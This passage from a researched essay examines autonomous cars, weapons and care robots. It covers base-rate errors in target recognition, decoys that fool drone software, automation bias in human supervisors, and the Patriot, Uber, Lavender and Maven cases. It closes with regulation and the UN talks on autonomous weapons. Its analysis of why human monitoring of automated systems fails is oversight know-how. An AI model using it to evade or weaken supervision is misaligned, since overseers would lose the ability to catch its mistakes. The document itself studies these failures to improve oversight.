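Even a published accuracy figure could mislead. Suppose a weapon searches a village of 1,000 people, 50 of them fighters. Its software correctly flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. The expected numbers are

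fighters flagged: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5

civilians flagged: 0.05 × 950 = 47.5.

Half of the people it flags are civilians, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. The errors add up because there are 19 civilians for every fighter. The same software gives very different results in other places:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
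|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

A commander therefore needs to know roughly how many fighters are present before she can interpret the manufacturer's figure, and in a village she may only be able to guess. In the original example, the software would need a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to flag ten fighters for every civilian. Engineers can lower the rate by requiring a closer match before the software flags someone, but it will then miss more fighters.

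A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 45 fighters and between two and three civilians flagged. But if the first check flagged a man because he was carrying a long tool that looked like a rifle, a second program or a person may make the same mistake from the same picture. Tanks are easier to identify because few civilian vehicles look like them. This gives some statistical support to the Red Cross proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects such as tanks.

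The same calculation applies to soldiers. A sentry who wrongly suspects 5% of civilians would also point his rifle at as many civilians as fighters. Ronald Arkin may be right that robots could do better, but to show it he would need error rates for both soldiers and robots, measured in similar places with similar proportions of fighters.

### Familiar streets and an enemy who adapts

Last month's crash rate for Waymo's cars is a reasonable guide to next month's, so long as the company does not change the software or the area too much. The cars repeatedly drive many of the same streets, and pedestrians do not try to deceive them. In war, the enemy studies what the software recognises and tries to defeat it. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets as a way of fooling automatic guidance. CSIS reports that developers in turn design the software to detect decoys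 and camouflage.

Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of missile launchers in a trial. It is then used in an area with 10 real launchers and 30 inflatable decoys, which it mistakes for real ones half the time. On average, it will flag 9.5 real launchers and 15 decoys, so about 61% of its targets will be fake. The trial result was correct but is no longer of much use. Attacking a decoy could also harm civilians if it stands near them, for example in a farmyard.

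Failures of civil robots are also easier for outsiders to discover than failures of military ones. An American robotaxi company must tell the regulator when its car injures someone, and passers-by, police and insurers may also hold evidence. An army often investigates its own strikes and can keep the results secret. The videos it publishes usually show successful hits, so even with a thousand of them, outsiders could not work out how often its drones attacked the wrong vehicle.

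### What this means for homes and hospitals

Waymo's record shows that an autonomous robot can do better than people at a demanding task in public, after years of testing and in places its makers have prepared, but it doesn't show that a hospital robot will. A taxi can usually avoid harm by not touching anyone and by stopping when the situation is unclear. A robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch her, and stopping halfway may leave her suspended.

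The rare-event calculation also applies to robots that lift patients. If nurses drop one patient in every 20,000 lifts, a robot would have to complete about 60,000 lifts without a drop to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Ten robots doing 20 lifts a day each would take 300 days, during which the maker could not change the software. Small hospitals could reach that total sooner by pooling their records, if they all used the same robot in much the same way.

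The drone figures are even less useful to a hospital. They suggest that software can steer a machine accurately to an object that a person has chosen, which might help a robot fetch a cup, but they do not show that it can identify which patient needs help. Base rates matter here too, because if one in 1,000 of a patient's movements is a fall, a detector with the same 95% and 5% rates would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one, and staff would soon stop responding.

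Better records would settle much of the argument about how safe autonomous cars are. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and place, and whether anyone was supervising the car. Regulators could also ask for the software version and whether the car was carrying a passenger. They could publish deaths separately from injuries, and collect data on near misses and traffic violations for each encounter with a school bus or crossing.

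For weapons, independent testers would need to stage attacks with people who look like fighters but are not, and let an opposing team change its decoys between rounds. They should test soldiers on the same scenes and publish the errors made by both the soldiers and the weapons. Armies would also have to record what each weapon identified, what it hit and when it did not attack, and let an outside body check a sample. Armies will probably resist this during a war, since the enemy could use the records to learn which decoys work.

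Hospitals are in a much better position to find out how safe their robots are. They could introduce a lifting robot on wards chosen at random and compare injuries per lift with those on the other wards. They would also need to count the patients left waiting, because otherwise a robot that rarely lifted anyone would look very safe.

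## Whether human supervision works in practice

Armies and companies often respond to concerns about a robot's mistakes by having a person supervise it. For example, a soldier approves each target, or a safety driver watches the road, ready to take over. Supervision makes the robot's conduct more acceptable only if the person notices its mistakes and corrects them in time. Experiments and several fatal accidents suggest that people often fail to do so.

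A supervisor can also make things worse by overruling a machine that was right. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overturns. Together they make errors at a rate of

*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, she lowers the error rate to 4.9%, but if it is wrong only 1% of the time, she raises the rate to about 1.4%. This calculation gives all errors equal weight. Wrongly calling off an attack usually does less harm than letting a wrong one go ahead, so an army may reasonably prefer a supervisor who stops too many attacks.

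### How supervisors miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. People also become less attentive when they watch for a long time and little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

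Both problems tend to get worse as machines improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the formula, *d* falls as *p* falls. Someone who has watched a car make a thousand correct turns has little reason to expect a mistake at the next one.

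An alert supervisor still needs time and information. If she sees only a symbol on a screen, she may have no way to check whether it represents an airliner or a missile. She may also feel pressure to agree with the computer, because a mistake is harder to justify if she made it by rejecting the computer's advice than if she made it by accepting that advice.

### Advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to act as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, eight pictures appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to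 fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy was only 53.8%, little better than guessing. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants changed their identifications in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Making the robot look human made little difference, as people still changed their minds in 65.1% of cases when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box.

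The participants were not soldiers, and their task was a memory test that left them only about 55% confident in their first answers. Giving way was not obviously foolish. A participant who is right 72% of the time should defer to a robot that she believes is right 90% of the time. If such a robot made its mistakes independently of hers, the two would disagree in

0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 32%

of rounds, or about four out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about six, and two extra disagreements are not much of a warning. The experiment therefore says less about human gullibility than about how little protection a supervisor offers when she has only her memory to check the machine against.

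Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. They changed them in 23% of these rounds. Since the advice would have matched the first answer about half the time, they may have switched in nearly half of the rounds where it differed.

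People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after receiving its advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a system but not enough to recognise its limits. However, changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

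### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 young civilians with some university education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check it, the cadets followed the advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. This made almost no difference to the civilians.

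Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study did not test the effect of training, and students were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took the test three years after the civilians did.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 1,560 rounds in total (702 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis includes 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include some in which the AI merely confirmed the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

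People sometimes reject good advice, with terrible results. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral decisions, were also sceptical. Many doubted that a computer understood right and wrong, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. These are self-reports, which may not match what people do. People may also distrust a machine's moral advice but still trust it to identify targets. That distrust would offer little protection, because an officer who knows it is wrong to kill a farmer will still kill him if she accepts the machine's classification of him as a fighter.

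### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have threatened the battery. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

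British investigators found that the software's criteria for identifying this kind of missile were too broad. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When their screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

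Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a combination of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In the first accident, a person was in the loop but had little to add because he saw the same wrong label the software had produced. In the second, the officer thought he was preparing to fire, but his order was in effect the decision to fire.

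### From first detection to guilty plea in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself round a set route in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

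| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up at about this time |
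| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

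Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, Vasquez was supposed to recognise the danger and act, but the car gave her no warning. When the alarm sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

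The investigators also found that Uber had made inattention more likely and more dangerous. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the radar could interfere with Uber's own. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of the accident and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

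In March 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The next year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

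The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the kind of position Vasquez was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and its makers. This person has little control over the system but is easy to identify when something goes wrong.

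The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and he thinks anyone would have lost vigilance after so many routine circuits.

Green has a point about vigilance, but it doesn't excuse the television show. Losing concentration on a dull road is different from starting a programme before setting off, which broke the company's rules against using phones. Vasquez also had a working brake pedal and enough time to use it. She therefore only partly fits Elish's idea, though Uber's managers decided that she would work alone and that the software would give no warning and leave her to act. One party's blame does not have to reduce the other's, so a court could have held her fully responsible for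 her own conduct and still punished the company for its part.

The Patriot operator fits the description better. He was paying attention and did what the army had trained him to do. Blaming him for trusting the software would ignore the people who wrote the criteria and taught him to trust it.

### Targets in Gaza and Iran

The systems that have caused the most argument about supervision in war are software, not robots. Lavender in Gaza and Maven in the war with Iran help people choose targets, and people then decide whether to attack. They are relevant here because they test whether a person's approval adds much when a computer produces targets quickly.

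In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before an attack.

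If that is right, better reviewers would not have solved the problem. An officer who follows an order to accept doubtful identifications is not showing automation bias, and the responsibility lies with whoever set the threshold. If the original reports are right, the check was nearly useless. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes, and checking a target's sex would not distinguish a male civilian from a fighter.

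Maven combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, American commanders reportedly used it in the 2026 war with Iran to get in minutes information that used to take hours or days. The press reported nearly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If a person reviewed them one after another, they would have about 86 seconds for each.

Military staffs, however, review many targets at the same time. Before the war, 20 people in an American corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If everyone worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing else, 20 people could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes of staff time, and 2,000 people could give each target 24 hours. Planners may also have studied many of the targets for years before the war, so the speed of the attacks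 does not prove that the reviews were careless. But even a thorough old file does not show who is in a building on the day of the attack, so somebody has to check that shortly beforehand.

States are discussing a rule at the United Nations that would require a person to review every target. Such a rule would achieve little unless it also specified what the reviewer must be able to check.

### Remote help for taxis and home robots

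Remote staff for driverless taxis avoid the boredom that Vasquez faced because they answer requests instead of watching the road. Waymo had one assistant for every 43 cars in February 2026. Cruise had one for every 15 to 20 in late 2023, though its cars needed help more often.

Waymo's assistants do not seem overworked on an average day. They dealt with 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter, or about 73 an hour. With 70 assistants on duty, as there were in February, that is roughly one an hour each, although they also serve other states and Waymo may have changed the number on duty since.

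The average is misleading when many cars need help at once. After the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo said that a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights had created a backlog. If 1,000 cars requested help at the same moment and each request took a minute to answer, 70 assistants would need about 14 minutes to answer them all. Judging whether there are enough assistants therefore requires the peak number of requests and the time each one takes, as well as the staffing ratio.

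Assistants can also give a wrong answer, as one in Michigan did about the school bus in Austin. They could easily end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure of the wider system, because a wrong answer leaves a clearer record than the design that made the car depend on it.

Home robots rely on people more heavily. The robotics company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a humanoid that costs $20,000. If Neo cannot do a chore by itself, the owner can let a company employee control it remotely and see the home through its cameras. 1X says owners must approve these sessions, and can blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits.

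During such a session, one operator is fully occupied with one machine. It is easier to stay attentive while steering than while watching, so this is probably better supervision than Vasquez could provide. However, it lets a stranger see into someone's home, including the parts of it that visitors and children never agreed to show. Paying one operator per robot is also expensive, so companies will want each operator to look after several robots as the software improves, and operators would then go back to watching for rare mistakes. There seem to be no published figures for how many home robots each operator handles or how often operators have to step in.

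### Conditions for useful supervision

A supervisor needs information from outside the process she is checking. A second camera might have helped the Patriot crew, but a second person looking at the same label probably would not have. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, which reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in their own study had already answered, with no time limit, and most still yielded to the machine's advice. Thinking first is unlikely to help much if people have no new information to consider. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that supports designs that lead people to verify the output themselves, and warns that complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust.

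Supervision also has to fit the limits of human attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that can run out. If they are right, an officer who has to approve 1,000 routine targets may have little judgement left for the 20 difficult ones. It would then be better to send her only the difficult ones, if someone can reliably pick them out.

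A company should not count a person as a safeguard if she cannot react in time. Volvo's automatic braking would probably have done more to protect Herzberg than any instruction to pay attention. After the crash, Uber left the Volvo braking on and removed the one-second delay in its own software.

None of the experiments described here tested a remedy on trained soldiers making decisions about force. Kahn and colleagues could not measure what happens when a machine gives no warning and the person has to notice the danger alone, as in Tempe. Their participants also judged ten aircraft in about 12 minutes, while a real operator may watch for hours. A useful trial would randomly assign soldiers to different training and displays, and run for whole shifts with realistic images.

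Outside the laboratory, armies and companies could measure how well supervisors catch errors by planting known mistakes. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage and recording whether screeners notice. An army could add civilian buildings to the target lists that officers review in exercises, and a taxi company could send its assistants recorded scenes with known answers. These tests would also need to include correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake. There are no public figures on how often reviewers in Gaza or Iran rejected proposed targets, and such figures would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the proposals were wrong.

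## Whether rules are keeping up with deployment

Independent tests, crash reports and limits on a supervisor's workload protect people only if someone can require them. Many critics think robots are spreading faster than governments can agree on such requirements. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said afterward, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

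Comparing the dates of deployment and regulation is a simple way to test this claim, but where no rule exists, the measured delay grows by a year every year, regardless of what the machines do.

| Robots | Deployment | Rule | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in California | Paid rides from 2022 | Permits for cars without a driver from 2018 | Rule |
| Driverless taxis in Texas | Waymo's service in Austin from March 2025 | Law requiring state authorisation, June 2025 | Deployment |
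| Driverless cars in Germany | No large taxi service yet | National law of 2021 | Rule |
| Driverless cars across the United States | Public rides in Phoenix from October 2020 | Federal order to report crashes, June 2021 | Deployment |
| Humanoids for the home | Orders from October 2025 | Dedicated safety standard apparently unfinished | Deployment |
| Munitions that hunt radars | In service since the 1990s | No specific treaty | Deployment |

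Rules tended to come before deployment where a company needed permission to start. Britain's 2024 Act, which is not yet fully in operation, follows the same pattern. The table therefore does not show the gap between rules and deployment widening everywhere.

### Permits for driverless cars

California set rules for test cars with a safety driver in 2014 and for cars without one in 2018. A company needs separate permits to test with a driver, to test without one and to offer the cars to the public. A taxi operator also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Because the state controls these permits, it could quickly suspend Cruise's driverless service after the company's 2023 accident without proving negligence in court.

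A state's permit requirement is less effective if companies can move their testing to a neighboring state that has none. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat at the wheel. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no comparable permit and where the governor welcomed them. Fifteen months later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg there.

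Texas acted later than California. In 2017 it stopped its cities from regulating driverless cars, but it did not pass a law requiring a state permit until 2025, about three months after Waymo's service opened in Austin.

A rule can also exist for decades before anyone can enforce it against a robot. California's traffic law applied to driverless cars from the start, but police had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice to the company instead.

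Federal regulators have mostly acted after deployment. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, connects the duty to report crashes with the large number of self-driving operations in the United States. The order requiring these reports came eight months after Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. The delay did little harm, and the reports have since made independent studies of crash rates possible. Cummings wants armies to learn from the cars' failures and recommends more partnerships for testing AI in weapons.

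### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before most of the robots it may affect were on sale. It requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing them must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is sensible because supervisors often defer to machines. But the Act leaves driverless cars mainly to vehicle law, and it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

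European legislators then widened the gap between rules and deployment by postponing the duties. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date for listed high-risk uses, such as some biometric identification, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products already covered by European safety law, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

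The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is more specific about robots. It is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must stay within its defined task and the space its maker intended it to move in. People must be able to correct it at any time, and it must be possible to record data about its safety decisions. An outside body will also have to assess some safety components that use machine learning.

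These rules would have helped in the imagined nursing home, where a delivery robot learned to squeeze between the chairs and the wall. The maker would have had to decide whether that space was part of the robot's permitted area. If it was, the regulation would not have prevented the shortcut, but someone would have been responsible for assessing the risk. A robot that reaches the market before the new date has to meet only the older requirements, which legislators wrote before such machines existed.

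### A humanoid that cannot simply switch off

Safety standards turn general duties into tests engineers can carry out. One standard, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and another, from 2014, covers personal care robots. Neither was written mainly for machines that must keep moving to stay upright.

A factory arm can usually make itself safe by cutting power to its motors and locking its brakes. A two-legged robot that does the same may fall on someone nearby. It could instead step back or lower itself to the floor, but that takes time, needs working motors and may not be possible on a staircase. A standard therefore has to specify how quickly the robot must reach a stable position, what it should do if it cannot, and how near people may be.

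The International Organization for Standardization has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, but it seems not to have finished it. Even a finished industrial standard would not settle what is safe in a home, because factories can train their workers and fence off an area, while a family has visitors, pets and toddlers. 1X was taking orders for its Neo home robot before there was an agreed test for the danger of a robot losing its balance. The company can still test Neo carefully by its own methods, but buyers have no common standard for comparing it with rival robots.

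### Washington's directive

The American defence department issued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, more than seven years before the disputed drone attacks in Libya. The directive, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces receive them. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement and that the weapon has worked in tests under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.

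The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. It exempts several kinds from the senior review, including some human-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. The department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. It can also change the directive without asking Congress. A rewrite ordered in June 2026 does not seem to be public yet.

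The United States had a rule before most of the deployments that worry critics, but the Defense Department sets that rule for itself. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many weapons have gone through the department's review or whether any have failed it.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the defence department demanded that Anthropic allow its Claude models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own. He did not call such weapons wrong in principle, and thought they might one day be important for national defence. He offered to work with the department to make the technology more reliable.

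The department answered that the law and its own policies should decide how it fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and an army needs to know that its software will not become unavailable during a war. But a company that knows its product is unreliable has good reason not to sell it for uses where mistakes kill people. Makers of other dangerous equipment also set conditions of use.

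President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to treat the company as a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. Anthropic sued in March. The dispute came just before a session of the UN expert group. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, noted that autonomous weapons were then at the centre of public attention.

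The refusal is a weak substitute for regulation. It covers only one company's models, the company can reverse it, and a competitor may accept the contract the company declines. Many autonomous weapons, such as munitions that home in on radar signals, don't need a large language model.

### Thirteen years of talks

International talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts followed, and by 2019 states had accepted guiding principles. At the 2021 review conference, states failed to agree on binding limits and sent the subject back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

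In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task. The experts were to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, according to CCW (2025), the report of a meeting of the parties. They had ten days of formal meetings a year for this. The parties cut their own annual meeting in November 2025 from three days to one and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

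The group adopted its final report late on 4 September 2026, or early the next morning by some accounts. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, lists the main contents in the transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. States agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, on the need for control and human judgement to comply with the law of armed conflict, and on measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability. Users must also be able to understand the weapons' anticipated effects in different circumstances.

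The description settled a years-long dispute among states over how to define autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If all three functions are necessary, a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator has marked would fall outside the definition. However, states kept changing the text until September, so the wording they adopted may differ from the December draft.

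### What states removed

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, criticised the final report because states had removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. States had also narrowed the legal basis from all international law to international humanitarian law. It blamed a group of states that included Russia and the United States.

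Campaigners' description of these as last-day cuts seems only partly right. Austria's delegate confirmed that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. But Acheson (2026) had already noted in January, in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Some of that language may have been restored in a later draft and then cut again. The document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes versions from June, July and 3 September, so readers can trace each phrase through them.

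Delegations also viewed the report's treatment of human control differently. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, while the United States praised the paragraphs on the subject as a critical advance. Both may be right, since a text can explain why control matters without giving commanders practical guidance. Italy pointed out that the report allows people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". That wording would allow a ship's automatic defences to work within limits set in advance, but it could also let a government claim indirect control over a weapon nobody can recall.

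The cuts matter more for some weapons than others. A duty to make a weapon's choices explainable would hardly affect a munition with a simple seeker, but it might rule out one with a trained network that its engineers cannot explain. A duty to understand the anticipated effects could still exclude the munition with the network, though a government could argue that repeated tests were enough to meet that duty.

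### The vote in New York

On 29 October the General Assembly's committee on disarmament voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Iran, Saudi Arabia and China were among those that abstained.

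A year earlier, 156 states had supported a milder resolution, which Stop Killer Robots reported as asking the parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Support grew even though the request became stronger. But such Assembly resolutions cannot bind members, and a government gives up very little by voting for one. Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states that had expressed support during the expert talks for moving to negotiations. Seventy of those were parties to the Convention, or about 55% of its 128 members.

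Some positions are harder to classify than the vote suggests:

- China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", in the account of the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who regards its ambiguity as deliberate. In September it spoke in favour of developing rules by consensus.
- France told the September meeting that a new mandate could include negotiations, but said it would work towards one that everyone could accept.
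- India wanted the group to continue deliberating and share experience of applying the agreed elements. It warned against stigmatising the technology.
- South Africa wanted negotiations, but opposed moving them outside the Convention.
- The United Kingdom welcomed the report and spoke of momentum without calling for a treaty.

In October, the United States proposed a five-year process to produce a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Campaigners and the Red Cross wanted binding rules within one year.

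### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, and the parties could not adopt an agenda without its agreement. Much of the remaining work took place behind closed doors.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed published account of what followed. According to Magnus Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text listed alternatives beside the important words. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though few people seemed to know what it would be. After midnight, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol"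 and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The headline of Løvold's article blames both Russia and the United States, but he mentions only Russian objections when he describes the last night. The evidence against the United States is its October vote, its proposal for a non-binding instrument and its part in weakening earlier drafts. The United States probably welcomed the result, but the published accounts do not show that it would have blocked the two o'clock text on its own.

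Anews reported that the experts now have two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

She has a reasonable point. The new mandate is to produce the instrument itself, where the old one was to produce only elements of it. "Elaborate" is also stronger than it sounds. In 2019, on a proposal led by Russia, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the Geneva group could spend two years on a text and then find that one member will accept it only as advice.

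### One objection is enough

The consensus rule explains much of the delay. Suppose each of the 128 parties had an independent 1% chance of blocking a proposal. The chance that nobody did would be

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

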